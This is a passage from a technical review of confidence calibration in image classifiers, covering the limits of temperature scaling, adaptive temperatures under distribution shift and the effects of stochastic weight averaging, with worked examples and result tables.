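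Adding validation images helps only up to a point. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025), temperature scaling on ImageNet stopped improving at moderate validation sizes, since adjusting a single number can correct only so much. Images held out for validation also can't be used for training, and *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that holding out too many made the networks worse overall. A few thousand images are usually plenty, and a few hundred will do if the network makes enough mistakes on them.

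### Refine first, calibrate afterwards

Temperature scaling also affects which checkpoint to keep. Developers often keep the one with the lowest validation NLL, but in the 2017 experiments a ResNet's NLL got worse late in training while its accuracy was still improving. Berta and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the NLL is the sum of calibration error, which the best possible remapping of the probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain and reflects how well the network tells the classes apart. The two errors usually reach their lowest points at different epochs, so the checkpoint with the lowest NLL usually minimises neither.

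Fitting a temperature after training can reduce calibration error but doesn't change refinement error. Berta and colleagues therefore fit a temperature after every epoch and keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation NLL after scaling. They tested this with two network designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers, training each network ten times on each dataset. Test NLL was generally lower than when they chose the checkpoint by unscaled NLL and scaled it afterwards. Choosing by validation accuracy gave less consistent results. The method adds little computation, because the fit uses logits that the validation run already produces. All of these tests used clean data.

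### What one temperature cannot correct

Berta and colleagues prove that a single temperature can remove all calibration error in one simple case. The case has two equally common classes, whose features follow normal distributions with different means but the same spread, and a classifier that computes its logit as a weighted sum of the features. If one class is more common, the correction also needs an added constant. If the spreads differ, the ideal correction includes the square of the logit, as Berta and colleagues show in the paper on matrix scaling. Real classifiers rarely meet the conditions of the simple case, so some error usually remains even with unlimited validation data.

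Overlapping classes cause a more serious problem. A small, dark photograph might be equally likely to show a dog or a cat, and a good classifier would give each a probability of one half. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) studies networks that fit every training label with high confidence. Near a training image labelled "dog", such a network gives "dog" almost all the probability, even if half of the similar images show cats. A higher temperature takes probability away from "dog" but spreads it over every other class, not just "cat".

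A classifier with 100 classes might give every image one high logit for "dog" and 99 equal lower ones, when half the images are dogs and half are cats. The temperature that minimizes NLL then gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 and every other class, including "cat", about 0.005. The NLL is 2.99, compared with 0.69 for the correct probabilities and 4.61 for equal probabilities across all 100 classes. The ECE is zero because the classifier predicts "dog" with a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, so ECE alone would not show that the probability for "cat" is far too low.

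Chidambaram and Ge's theorem covers the general case. It makes these assumptions:

- On every training image, the logit of the labelled class exceeds all others by more than log k, where k is the number of classes.
- That logit changes little between a training image and its close neighbours.
- The classes are of roughly equal size, and a fixed share of them overlap with a few others.

If the overlap covers at least a fraction 1 − α of each such class, the average distance between the scaled and the true probabilities (their Kullback–Leibler divergence) is at least proportional to (1 − α − 1/k) log k. This holds even if someone who knows the true probabilities chooses the temperature. Assigning equal probability to every class also gives an error that grows with log k, so temperature scaling is asymptotically no better than random guessing as the number of classes grows. As the overlap disappears,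 α approaches 1 and the theorem no longer gives a useful bound.

Their experiments are less convincing than the theorem. They compared temperature scaling with Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels, on artificial data with two classes. As the overlap between the classes grew, the NLL rose from 0.26 to 4.30 with temperature scaling, but only from 0.19 to 0.82 with Mixup. However, a very high temperature gives both classes a probability of 0.5 and an NLL of 0.69, whatever the network, so a value of 4.30 suggests that the search stopped far from the best temperature. The same problem seems to affect their CIFAR-100 network without added label noise, whose NLL of 5.50 is above the 4.61 that equal probabilities would give. Mixup may still be the better choice for overlapping classes, but its lead is probably smaller than these results suggest. Anyone fitting a temperature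 can check that the scaled NLL on the validation images is no higher than the NLL at T = 1 and no higher than log k, where k is the number of classes.

Temperature scaling also applies the same temperature to every image. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, found that the gap between confidence and accuracy varied widely across a ResNet's predictions on CIFAR-10. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction, including correct ones whose confidence was already too low.

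### Why a fixed temperature fails under shift

A temperature fitted on clean images makes the average true-class logit equal the average probability-weighted logit on those images, but shift can affect the two averages differently. The weighted logit depends only on the network's outputs and stays high as long as the logits are widely spread. The true-class logit also depends on how often the network is right. If blur causes many new errors but leaves the logits widely spread, the true-class average falls further than the weighted one, and the network becomes overconfident.

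A hypothetical network outputs logits of 4, 1 and 0 on every clean image and 2.4, 0.6 and 0 on every blurred one. The true class has the highest logit on 94% of clean images, the middle logit on 4% and the lowest on 2%. On blurred images, the shares are 60%, 23% and 17%.

| | Clean | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 60% |
| Average true-class logit | 3.80 | 1.58 |
| Weighted logit at T = 1 | 3.79 | 1.99 |
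| Confidence at T = 1 | 94% | 80% |
| Signed calibration error at T = 1 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Confidence at T = 1.9 | 75% | 60% |
| Signed calibration error at T = 1.9 | +0.19 | 0.00 |

On clean images the two averages almost agree at T = 1, so the temperature fitted on validation data is very close to 1. On blurred images the weighted logit is 0.41 too high. The blur lowered the confidence from 94% to 80%, but not by enough. For T = 1 to remain correct, the blur would have had to shrink the logits to about 1.27, 0.32 and 0.

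No single temperature calibrates the network on both clean and blurred images. A temperature of 1.9 corrects its confidence on blurred images but makes it underconfident on clean ones, as the temperature fitted to foggy street scenes did earlier. Fitting one temperature to an equal mixture of both sets gives T = 1.3, which leaves confidence too low on clean images (87%) and too high on blurred images (71%).

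The outputs alone are also not enough to detect the problem. At the best temperature, the NLL on the validation images equals the average entropy of the predictions. On the blurred images at T = 1, the entropy is 0.64 and the NLL is 1.05, but computing the NLL and noticing the gap requires labels for those images.

Real networks can behave like this one. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained a ResNet-50 to sort photographs into 25 broad categories and tested it on kinds of object within those categories that it had never seen. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, but mean confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Su and colleagues also found that, across four datasets, the unseen kinds lowered confidence by an average of 9.9 points, while image corruptions that caused the same loss of accuracy lowered it by 17.3. So two shifts that reduce accuracy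 equally can need different temperatures.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that the ECE after temperature scaling was low on mildly corrupted images but rose sharply as the corruption got stronger. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found the same pattern on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The temperature would have to change with the images to stay right under shift, and adaptive versions of the method attempt this.

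## Adjusting the temperature for unfamiliar inputs

A temperature fitted on clean images can fail to improve calibration under shift, or even make it worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, it left the satellite network's ECE almost unchanged under simulated cloud, and Hekler and colleagues found that recalibrated networks can be worse calibrated than uncorrected ones under severe shift. The alternative depends on whether the user has a few labelled images from the new conditions, only unlabelled images, or none.

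### A few labelled images

A user who has labels for the new images can fit T again on them. In *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) measured how much this can help on Office-Home, a dataset that shows objects from 65 categories as artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. They trained each network on labelled images in one style and unlabelled images in another, then measured its calibration on the second style. Over nine pairs of styles, the average ECE was 26.8% without correction, 16.8% with a temperature fitted on the first style and 6.2% with one fitted using labels from the second. The last figure is a best case that a handful of labels would not achieve.

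With fewer labels, the temperature is less certain. The blurred images of the previous section, with logits 2.4, 0.6 and 0 and an accuracy of 60%, need a temperature of 1.9. The standard-error formula given there leads to these rough values:

| Labelled images | Standard error of T | Standard error of the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 1,600 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

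Quadrupling the number of labels halves the uncertainty. At T = 1 this network's confidence was 0.20 too high, so refitting T with even 25 labels would usually bring it closer to the accuracy. The values in the last column are almost the same as the standard error of the accuracy measured on those images, √(0.6 × 0.4 / n). Anyone with enough labels to estimate the accuracy therefore has enough to refit T.

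*The Verification Tax* (2026) derives the same square-root rate for two classes. Its approximations imply that T becomes harder to fit as errors become rarer in very accurate networks, although the paper argues that rarer errors make T easier to fit. At an error rate ε, each label provides information of about ε log²(1/ε), which is 0.21 when 1% of predictions are wrong and 0.05 when 0.1% are. A network that remains very accurate in the new conditions therefore needs more labels to fit T.

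A single temperature soon stops improving with extra labels, as it does on clean images. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested this on a model that doesn't classify images. With temperature scaling, the average ECE was 0.089 with ten labelled items for each type of decision and 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling, which also adds a fitted constant, first had a lower ECE at 40 items and reached 0.046 with 320.

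A refitted temperature suits only the conditions in which its images were taken, so images from the next scanner or camera need to be labelled too. The labelled images must also be a random sample. If a hospital labels only the scans its staff find doubtful, the network will probably seem less accurate than it is, and T will be too high.

### Only unlabelled images

Without new labels, the user can give more weight to the validation images that resemble the new ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 validation photographs show streets by day and 100 show them at night, but half of the new photographs show night. If each day image counts 0.56 times and each night image five times, the validation set has the same mix as the new photographs. The user then fits T to the weighted set. In general, the weight is

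w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is the probability density of image x under the old conditions and q(x) is its density under the new ones. Nobody knows these densities, so Wang and colleagues train a simple classifier to tell old images from new ones by the network's internal features. With equal numbers of both,

w(x) = P(new | x) / P(old | x)

An image that this classifier considers 80% likely to be new gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

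Weighting requires two assumptions, which *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states in a study of language models as judges. A given image must have the same class probabilities in both settings, and every kind of new image must also occur among the old ones. The first fails if two hospitals label the same borderline scan differently, and the second fails if the new images include foggy photographs but the validation set has none to weight more heavily.

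When a kind of image is rare in the validation set, a few examples get very large weights and dominate the fit. Even in the street example, a temperature fitted to the 1,000 weighted images is about as uncertain as one fitted to 360 equally weighted images, by the formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw².

Wang and colleagues' method, TransCal, raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the largest weights most. It also corrects for chance variation, and it chooses T and λ together to minimise the weighted ECE. On Office-Home the average ECE fell from 16.8% to 13.5%, about a third of the way to the 6.2% possible with labels. TransCal was slightly worse than ordinary temperature scaling on two of the nine pairs. An older weighting method without these safeguards averaged 19.8%, worse than the original 16.8%. One weakness of TransCal is that it picks the λ that makes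 the estimated error small, which may not be the one that makes the estimate accurate.

*Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* (2024) attributes the failure of weighting to the drop in accuracy between the old and new images. If the weights were exact and both assumptions held, the weighted validation images would show this drop. But networks adapted to the new images often learn features that make the two sets look alike. A classifier using those features then finds little difference between the sets and gives weights close to 1, even if the network is much less accurate on the new images.

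The 2024 method instead estimates the accuracy on the new images and calibrates on them directly. The paper reports consistent improvements over earlier methods, but the method's success depends on that estimate. For the blurred images, matching the mean confidence to an estimated accuracy of 0.60 gives T = 1.9. An estimate of 0.70 would give T = 1.3 and leave the mean confidence 0.10 too high.

*PseudoCal* (2023) also uses only the new images. It blends pairs of them, labels the blends using the network's own predictions and fits T to these labelled blends. Correct predictions lower T and wrong ones raise it, so the method works only if the network's right and wrong answers on the blends follow roughly the same pattern as on the real images.

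### Deliberately damaged validation images

A user with no images from the new conditions can imitate a shift. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, do this in three steps:

1. Add random Gaussian noise to every pixel of the validation images.
2. Vary the strength of the noise to make ten versions of the set, so that accuracy falls in equal steps from its clean value to chance.
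3. Pool the ten versions, keep the original labels and fit T to all of them.

They tested the resulting temperature on types of damage not used to fit it. For CIFAR-10 these were rotations, shears, shifts and zooms, and for ImageNet they were the usual corruptions. The average ECE of a CIFAR-10 VGG19 fell from 15.8% with a temperature fitted on clean data to 5.3% with the new one. All four CIFAR-10 networks improved, but only five of the seven ImageNet networks did, and the ECE of the ImageNet VGG19 rose from 4.5% to 9.3%. The CIFAR-10 test is more demanding, because the ImageNet corruptions include several kinds of noise that resemble the noise used for fitting.

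The method does worst on clean images. On these and on mildly shifted images, the ImageNet networks were about as badly calibrated as with no correction. A single temperature fitted to every level of damage is a compromise, like the T = 1.3 that suited neither the clean nor the blurred images in the previous section. Tomani and colleagues largely avoided this problem with isotonic regression, which maps old probabilities to new ones through a fitted step function. Isotonic regression is more flexible than a single temperature, but it can change the predicted class.

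### A temperature for each image

Other methods compute a separate temperature for each image, so that clear images can get a low temperature and damaged ones a high temperature. Joy and colleagues attach two small networks to a trained classifier. The first is a variational autoencoder, which compresses the classifier's internal features and learns where each class lies in the compressed space. The second takes the log-likelihood of the image under each class and outputs a temperature.

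Both learn from held-out clean images. Here too, correct predictions pull T down and wrong ones push it up, so the temperature network learns to raise T where mistakes are common.

Using a separate temperature for each image left most of the calibration error on corrupted images. Compared with a single temperature for all images, it lowered the average ECE of a ResNet-50 from 12.7% to 10.9% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and that of a wider ResNet from 12.3% to 12.2% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

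*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* needs only two fitted numbers, a and b:

T(x) = a(1 − q(x)) + b

Here q(x) is the quantile of the network's confidence on image x, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If a and b are both 1, an image at the 90th percentile gets a temperature of 1.1 and one at the 10th percentile gets 1.9. A shifted image gets a higher temperature only if the shift has lowered the network's confidence. If the network misclassifies the image with high confidence, the image gets a low temperature, just as an easy clean image would.

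Separate temperatures are not enough on their own. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026), which studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, shows that a per-node temperature learned only from the original data fails in the same direction as a single temperature. Per-node temperatures can help when the shift affects some nodes more than others, but the method then needs a signal that identifies the nodes most affected.

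### Distance from the training data

One such signal is how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal features. The density-aware calibration of Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, works as follows:

1. Pass the training images through the network and store their features at several layers.
2. For a new image, measure the distance s_l at each layer l to its k-th nearest training image. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.
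3. Divide the logits by S(x) = w_0 + Σ_l w_l s_l.
4. Apply ordinary temperature scaling, or another correction, to the result.

The weights are fitted on clean validation images by minimising the squared error of the probabilities. The layer weights cannot be negative, because a negative weight would raise the classifier's confidence on outliers.

Averaged over clean images and five severities of corruption, the ECE of a VGG16 on CIFAR-100 fell from 11.5% with temperature scaling alone to 6.5% with the adjustment added. For a DenseNet on the same images, it only fell from 8.80% to 8.77%. Calibration on clean images changed little, which is an advantage over fitting the temperature on corrupted images.

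The method has to extrapolate, because the fit uses no shifted images. Suppose the network has one useful layer, in which clean images lie 0.6 from their neighbours and blurred ones 1.5. Weights of w_0 = 0.4 and w_1 = 1 would then give temperatures of 1.0 for clean images and 1.9 for blurred ones, which suit both kinds. But the fit estimates w_1 from the small differences in distance among clean images. If distance doesn't predict errors among those images, w_1 will be close to zero and every image will get nearly the same temperature. This may be why some networks gained almost nothing from the method.

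Density-aware calibration also requires stored training features and a nearest-neighbour search for every prediction. Tomani and colleagues acknowledge that choosing which layers to use can be difficult in networks with many layers.

### The energy of the logits

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use a signal that requires only the logits, the energy:

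F(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Larger logits give a lower energy. The energy is −4.07 for the clean logits 4, 1 and 0, and −2.63 for the blurred logits 2.4, 0.6 and 0. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities, so the energy contains information that the confidence lacks.

Kim and Kwon fit one normal distribution to the energies of correctly classified validation images. They fit another to the energies of misclassified validation images together with some unrelated images, such as house numbers for a network that classifies animals and vehicles. The temperature of a new image is

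T(x) = T_0 − θ_1 P_1(F(x)) + θ_2 P_2(F(x))

where T_0 is the ordinary fitted temperature, P_1 and P_2 are the densities of the two distributions, and θ_1 and θ_2 minimise the squared error of the probabilities. An energy typical of correct predictions lowers T, and one typical of mistakes raises it.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 5,000 validation images and only 100 unrelated ones. A DenseNet's ECE, averaged over clean images and five severities of corruption, fell from 9.3% with ordinary temperature scaling to 4.5%. The improvement on ImageNet was much smaller, from 5.5% to 4.9% for a DenseNet.

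A very unusual image can get the temperature meant for clean ones, because both densities approach zero for energies far from those seen during fitting, which returns T(x) to T_0. Adding density-aware calibration doesn't reliably help either. It lowered the ECE of a VGG19 from 11.9% to 9.0% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images but raised it from 6.0% to 7.8% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

### Adding unrelated images to an ordinary fit

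Unrelated images can also be used to fit a single temperature. A photograph of woven fabric has no correct class for a network that reads chest X-rays, so the usual NLL cannot score it. Roschewitz and colleagues give such an image a target of 1/C for each of the C classes. Its contribution to the loss is then

−(1/C) Σ_k log p_T(k | x)

This is lowest when all classes have the same probability, which happens as T goes to infinity. With b = 1/T as before, the slope of the contribution is

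Σ_k p_b(k | x) z_k − (1/C) Σ_k z_k

or the probability-weighted logit minus the plain average. The softmax gives larger logits more weight, so the slope is positive unless all the logits are equal. Lowering b, and so raising T, always reduces the loss on an unrelated image. The fitted T is where this upward push balances the effect of the validation images. Kim and Kwon use a target of zero for every class instead, but under their squared-error loss this also favours equal probabilities.

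The method assumes that a temperature high enough to reduce confidence on meaningless images will also suit shifted ones. Roschewitz and colleagues used the same set of texture photographs for classifiers of everything from animals to mammograms, and found that this usually improved the calibration of single networks under natural shift.

Each unrelated image raises T further, so the number added matters. Roschewitz and colleagues settled on about 10% of the size of the validation set, though the best share varied between datasets. Clean validation images alone cannot be used to choose the share, because calibration on them is best when no unrelated images are added.

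### The price on clean images

Most of these remedies also raise the temperature applied to clean images, which makes the predictions for them underconfident. For example, suppose the earlier hypothetical network, which is right on 94% of clean images and 60% of blurred ones, gives every unrelated image logits of 3, 1 and 0. The table shows the temperature fitted to 100 clean validation images plus different numbers of unrelated ones.

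| Unrelated images | Fitted T | Confidence on clean images | Confidence on blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 94% | 80% |
| 10 | 1.16 | 90% | 75% |
| 50 | 1.64 | 80% | 64% |

With 50 unrelated images, the confidence on blurred images is only 4 points too high, but on clean images it is 14 points too low. A user who reviews every prediction below 85% would now review all the clean images, although the network is right on 94% of them. Adding 50 unrelated images gives a lower overall ECE than adding none only if more than about 46% of the images being classified are blurred. With ten, the threshold is about 40%.

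## Averaging weights during training

Temperature scaling and its variants correct the outputs of a finished network, whereas stochastic weight averaging (SWA) changes the network late in training. It produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. Izmailov and colleagues designed SWA to improve accuracy, so its effect on calibration is a by-product and can be good or bad.

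### The algorithm

Most image classifiers learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the program computes the loss on a small random batch of training images and moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the length of the step. Every batch is different, so the steps are noisy, and ordinary training gradually lowers the learning rate to let the weights settle. SWA keeps the learning rate fairly high and removes the noise by averaging:

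1. Train the network in the usual way for all of the planned epochs (passes through the training images), or for about 75% of them.
2. Continue training with a learning rate that is either constant or cyclical.
3. At the end of every epoch or cycle, add the current weights to a running average.
4. After training, pass the training images once through the averaged network to recompute its batch-normalisation statistics.

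The update in step 3 is

w_SWA ← (n · w_SWA + w) / (n + 1)

where w is the current set of weights and n is the number of sets already in the average. A cyclical learning rate falls in a straight line from a high value α₁ to a low value α₂ and then jumps back. At step i of training, with cycles of c steps, it is

α(i) = (1 − t) α₁ + t α₂, where t = ((i − 1) mod c + 1) / c.

A constant learning rate moves the weights further between saves, but a falling one makes each saved network more accurate. Izmailov and colleagues usually got the best results with a rate between the highest and lowest values of the ordinary schedule. For a wide ResNet, the ordinary schedule fell from 0.1 to 0.001, and they used a constant 0.01 for SWA.

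Skipping step 1 makes training slower and less stable, though it can still work. Izmailov and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 from a random start at a constant learning rate of 0.05 for 300 epochs and averaged the weights from epoch 140 onwards. The individual networks were about 65% accurate, but the network with the averaged weights reached 81.7%.

If the learning rate in step 2 is close to zero, the weights hardly move and the average is almost the same as the last network. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024) observed this in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* with a method similar to SWA that gives recent weights more influence. Their averaged ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 peaked at epoch 150 and then declined as the learning rate fell further.

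The deep-learning library PyTorch has included SWA since version 1.6. Its developers note that users can take a network that has already finished training and run SWA for a few more epochs.

### Why the averaged network needs an extra pass

Batch normalisation takes each signal inside the network, subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation. During training, these two statistics come from the current batch. The network also keeps running estimates of them, which it uses later to classify single images. But the averaged network has never processed a batch, so it has no estimates of its own, and the estimates from the networks that were averaged don't match its signals.

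For example, suppose noise in the weights accounts for 20% of a signal's variance in each saved network, and averaging removes nearly all of it. The signal's true standard deviation is then about √0.8 ≈ 0.89 times the stored value. Dividing by the stored value makes the signal about 11% too small, and the next layer shrinks it again. In a plain chain of twenty such layers, the signal would shrink to about a tenth of its proper size.

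In experiments by Morales-Brotons and colleagues, weight averages over the longest windows failed completely with the old batch normalisation statistics but recovered full performance once the statistics were recomputed. Networks without batch normalisation, including most transformers, don't need this step.

The images for this pass should come from the training set, not the test set. Anyone who also wants temperature scaling should fit the temperature after this pass, because the pass changes the logits.

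### Accuracy and cost

Izmailov and colleagues compared SWA with ordinary training in 2018. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, averaged over three runs.

| Images | Network | Ordinary training | SWA, same number of epochs | SWA, 1.5 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 93.25 | 93.59 | 93.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 | 95.28 | 95.56 | 95.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 96.18 | 96.45 | 96.79 |
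| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 72.55 | 73.91 | 74.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-164 | 78.49 | 79.77 | 80.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 80.82 | 81.46 | 82.15 |

In the last column, SWA trained for longer than the ordinary networks, but more epochs had stopped improving those networks, so the comparison is fairer than the difference in training suggests. On ImageNet, ten extra epochs of SWA raised the accuracy of three pretrained networks by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, for example from 76.15% to 76.97% for a ResNet-50.

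Later experiments confirm gains of this size. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that SWA raised the accuracy of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 81.07% to 82.71%, and that a moving average of the weights raised it to 82.72%.

SWA needs little extra memory or computation. Storing one more copy of the weights increases memory use during training by around 10%, and the averaging takes almost no time. If SWA replaces the last quarter of ordinary training, the only significant extra computation is therefore the batch-normalisation pass.

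### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

SWA grew out of fast geometric ensembling, which averages the predictions of several networks saved from one training run. Izmailov and colleagues showed why averaging the networks' weights can give similar predictions.

Let f(w) be the probability that a network with weights w gives to one class for one image. Write each saved set of weights as w_i = w_SWA + Δ_i, so that the differences Δ_i add up to zero. Close to the average,

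f(w_i) ≈ f(w_SWA) + g · Δ_i + ½ Δ_iᵀ H Δ_i

where g holds the first derivatives of f at w_SWA and H the second derivatives. Averaging over the n networks removes the middle term, because the Δ_i cancel:

(1/n) Σ_i f(w_i) − f(w_SWA) ≈ (1/2n) Σ_i Δ_iᵀ H Δ_i.

The predictions of two saved networks differ by about g · (Δ_i − Δ_j), which is proportional to their distance in weight space. Averaging the networks' weights instead of their predictions changes the output by an amount proportional to the square of that distance, so halving the distance halves the difference between their predictions but reduces the change from averaging weights to a quarter.

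In practice, the gap between the ensemble's predictions and the weight-averaged network's was not negligible. Izmailov and colleagues ran fast geometric ensembling for 20 epochs with a ResNet on CIFAR-100. They compared two sets of class probabilities by the length of the difference between them. This averaged 0.126 for consecutive networks and 0.079 for the ensemble and the averaged network. The ensemble and the averaged network chose the same class for 95% of the test images, compared with at most 87% for consecutive networks.

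The squared term also matters for confidence. Suppose there are two classes and three saved networks, and the logits change linearly with the weights. The averaged network's logit gap between the classes is then the mean of the three networks' gaps.

| Image | Logit gaps of the three networks | Confidence after averaging weights | Confidence after averaging predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 0.881 | 0.880 |
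| Strange | 0.0, 2.0, 4.0 | 0.881 | 0.788 |

The networks' predictions for the strange image differ widely. Averaging these predictions lowers the confidence because the confidence curve flattens towards 1. Compared with a gap of 2, a gap of 4 raises a network's confidence by less than a gap of 0 lowers it. Averaging the weights cancels the differences before the softmax, so the strange image gets the same confidence as the familiar one.

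This suggests that, under shift, SWA can lower confidence on unfamiliar images only if the averaged weights happen to produce smaller logits for them. This inference comes from the expansion, which is reliable only for networks that are close together.

### Flat regions or less noise?

The usual explanation for SWA's accuracy is geometric. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) describes the idea that training often passes through regions of good weights but rarely reaches their centre, and that averaging moves the weights towards it. In a flat region, small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The loss on new images has a slightly different shape from the loss on training images, so a network in the middle of a flat region should have a lower loss on new images than one at the edge.

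Izmailov and colleagues tested this with a ResNet on CIFAR-100. They measured the loss and error while moving away from the SWA weights and from the ordinary weights in ten random directions. Both rose more slowly around the SWA weights. On the line between the two sets of weights, the ordinary weights were near the edge of a wide flat region, beyond which the loss rose steeply. They had a slightly lower training loss than the SWA weights, but their test error was about 1.5 points higher.

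*Why is parameter averaging beneficial in SGD?* (2023) argues that training tends to settle in flat regions because the noise in the steps in effect smooths the loss, which hides narrow dips. *SWAD* (2021) argues that flat regions improve accuracy on kinds of images absent from training, and proposes a version of SWA that averages much more often. Higher accuracy under shift doesn't guarantee better calibration, though, since confidence may rise as well.

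Critics doubt that flatness explains the benefit of SWA. Izmailov and colleagues themselves cite a 2017 argument by Dinh and colleagues that no known definition of sharpness can by itself explain accuracy on new data. *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate* (2023) connects averaging with the learning-rate schedule, since lowering the learning rate also reduces noise. In *Stochastic Weight Averaging Revisited*, Guo, Jin and Liu (2022) found that the benefit of SWA depends heavily on how far training has converged before averaging starts. They attribute most of the benefit to reduced variance.

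A recent analysis supports the noise explanation. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, model the end of training as a random walk in a bowl-shaped loss, in which the slope pulls the weights towards the minimum and the random batches push them away. In a direction with curvature λ, after averaging for a long time T, the expected loss above the minimum is about

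λ/4 for the last network and 1/(2T) for the averaged one,

in units that set the strength of the noise to 1. Averaging therefore divides this part of the loss by λT/2. If λT is 20, the loss falls to a tenth. In very flat directions, where λT is far below 1, the weights hardly move during the averaging period and there is almost no gain. The bowl has the same curvature everywhere, so in this model the improvement cannot come from finding a flatter place. The model doesn't rule out a further benefit from flatness in real networks, whose loss is not a perfect bowl.

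The same paper studies data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, here rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Ideally, a network gives the original and its three rotations the same class. Huang and colleagues prove that, under conditions that include very wide, well-trained networks and long averaging, SWA reduces the part of the loss caused by inconsistency between rotations by a larger factor than the loss as a whole.

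Their experiments support this. The table shows accuracy and consistency, where consistency is the share of an image's four rotations that receive the image's most common prediction, averaged over images.

| Images | Network | Accuracy before and after SWA | Consistency before and after SWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 90.1%, 94.7% | 95.4%, 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 54.8%, 60.2% | 81.4%, 87.5% |
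| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 65.9%, 74.9% | 87.9%, 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Small vision transformer | 61.6%, 76.3% | 88.7%, 96.0% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Small graph network | 72.4%, 72.2% | 91.1%, 93.0% |

Consistency improved in every image test, even where accuracy did not. Some of the accuracy gains are several times larger than those reported in 2018, which suggests that the unaveraged networks were still noisy. SWA raised the graph network's NLL from 1.18 to 1.35. The experiments don't measure calibration, and the networks had seen rotated images in training, so the results provide little evidence about confidence under an unexpected shift.

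### Calibration on clean images

The most detailed evidence on calibration comes from Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. They trained the CIFAR networks for 300 epochs and averaged the weights once per epoch after epoch 160. For ImageNet, they started from pretrained networks and trained for ten more epochs, saving the weights four times per epoch. The table gives the ECE with 20 bins. Its last column is for SWAG, which extends SWA by sampling networks around the average.

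| Images | Network | Ordinary | SWA | SWA with temperature | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.048 | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 0.187 | 0.151 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-164 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 0.018 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 0.048 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
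| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 0.048 | 0.061 | 0.018 | 0.028 |

SWA alone lowered the ECE of six networks and raised that of two, the wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and the ResNet-152 on ImageNet. Both of these became more accurate and had a lower NLL, so anyone checking only those two metrics would have missed the worse calibration. The wide ResNet's accuracy rose from 80.8% to 82.4%. If it was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence rose from about 85.6% to 89.2%, more than twice as much as its accuracy.

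Even where SWA helped, it often left a large calibration error. The VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 still had an ECE of 0.151, which a fitted temperature reduced to 0.029. Temperature scaling improved on plain SWA for all eight networks.

The table has no column for ordinary training with temperature scaling, so it doesn't show whether SWA still helps calibration once both networks have their own temperature. Guo and colleagues measured ordinary training with temperature scaling on ImageNet in 2017. Their ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 had ECEs of 0.019 and 0.020, almost the same as the 0.018 and 0.019 with SWA. The bins and validation images differed, but there is no sign of a useful difference in calibration.

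Morales-Brotons and colleagues made the comparison directly with their moving average. The table gives ECE as a percentage.

| Images | Network | Ordinary | Averaged | Ordinary with temperature | Averaged with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 3.58 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.04 |
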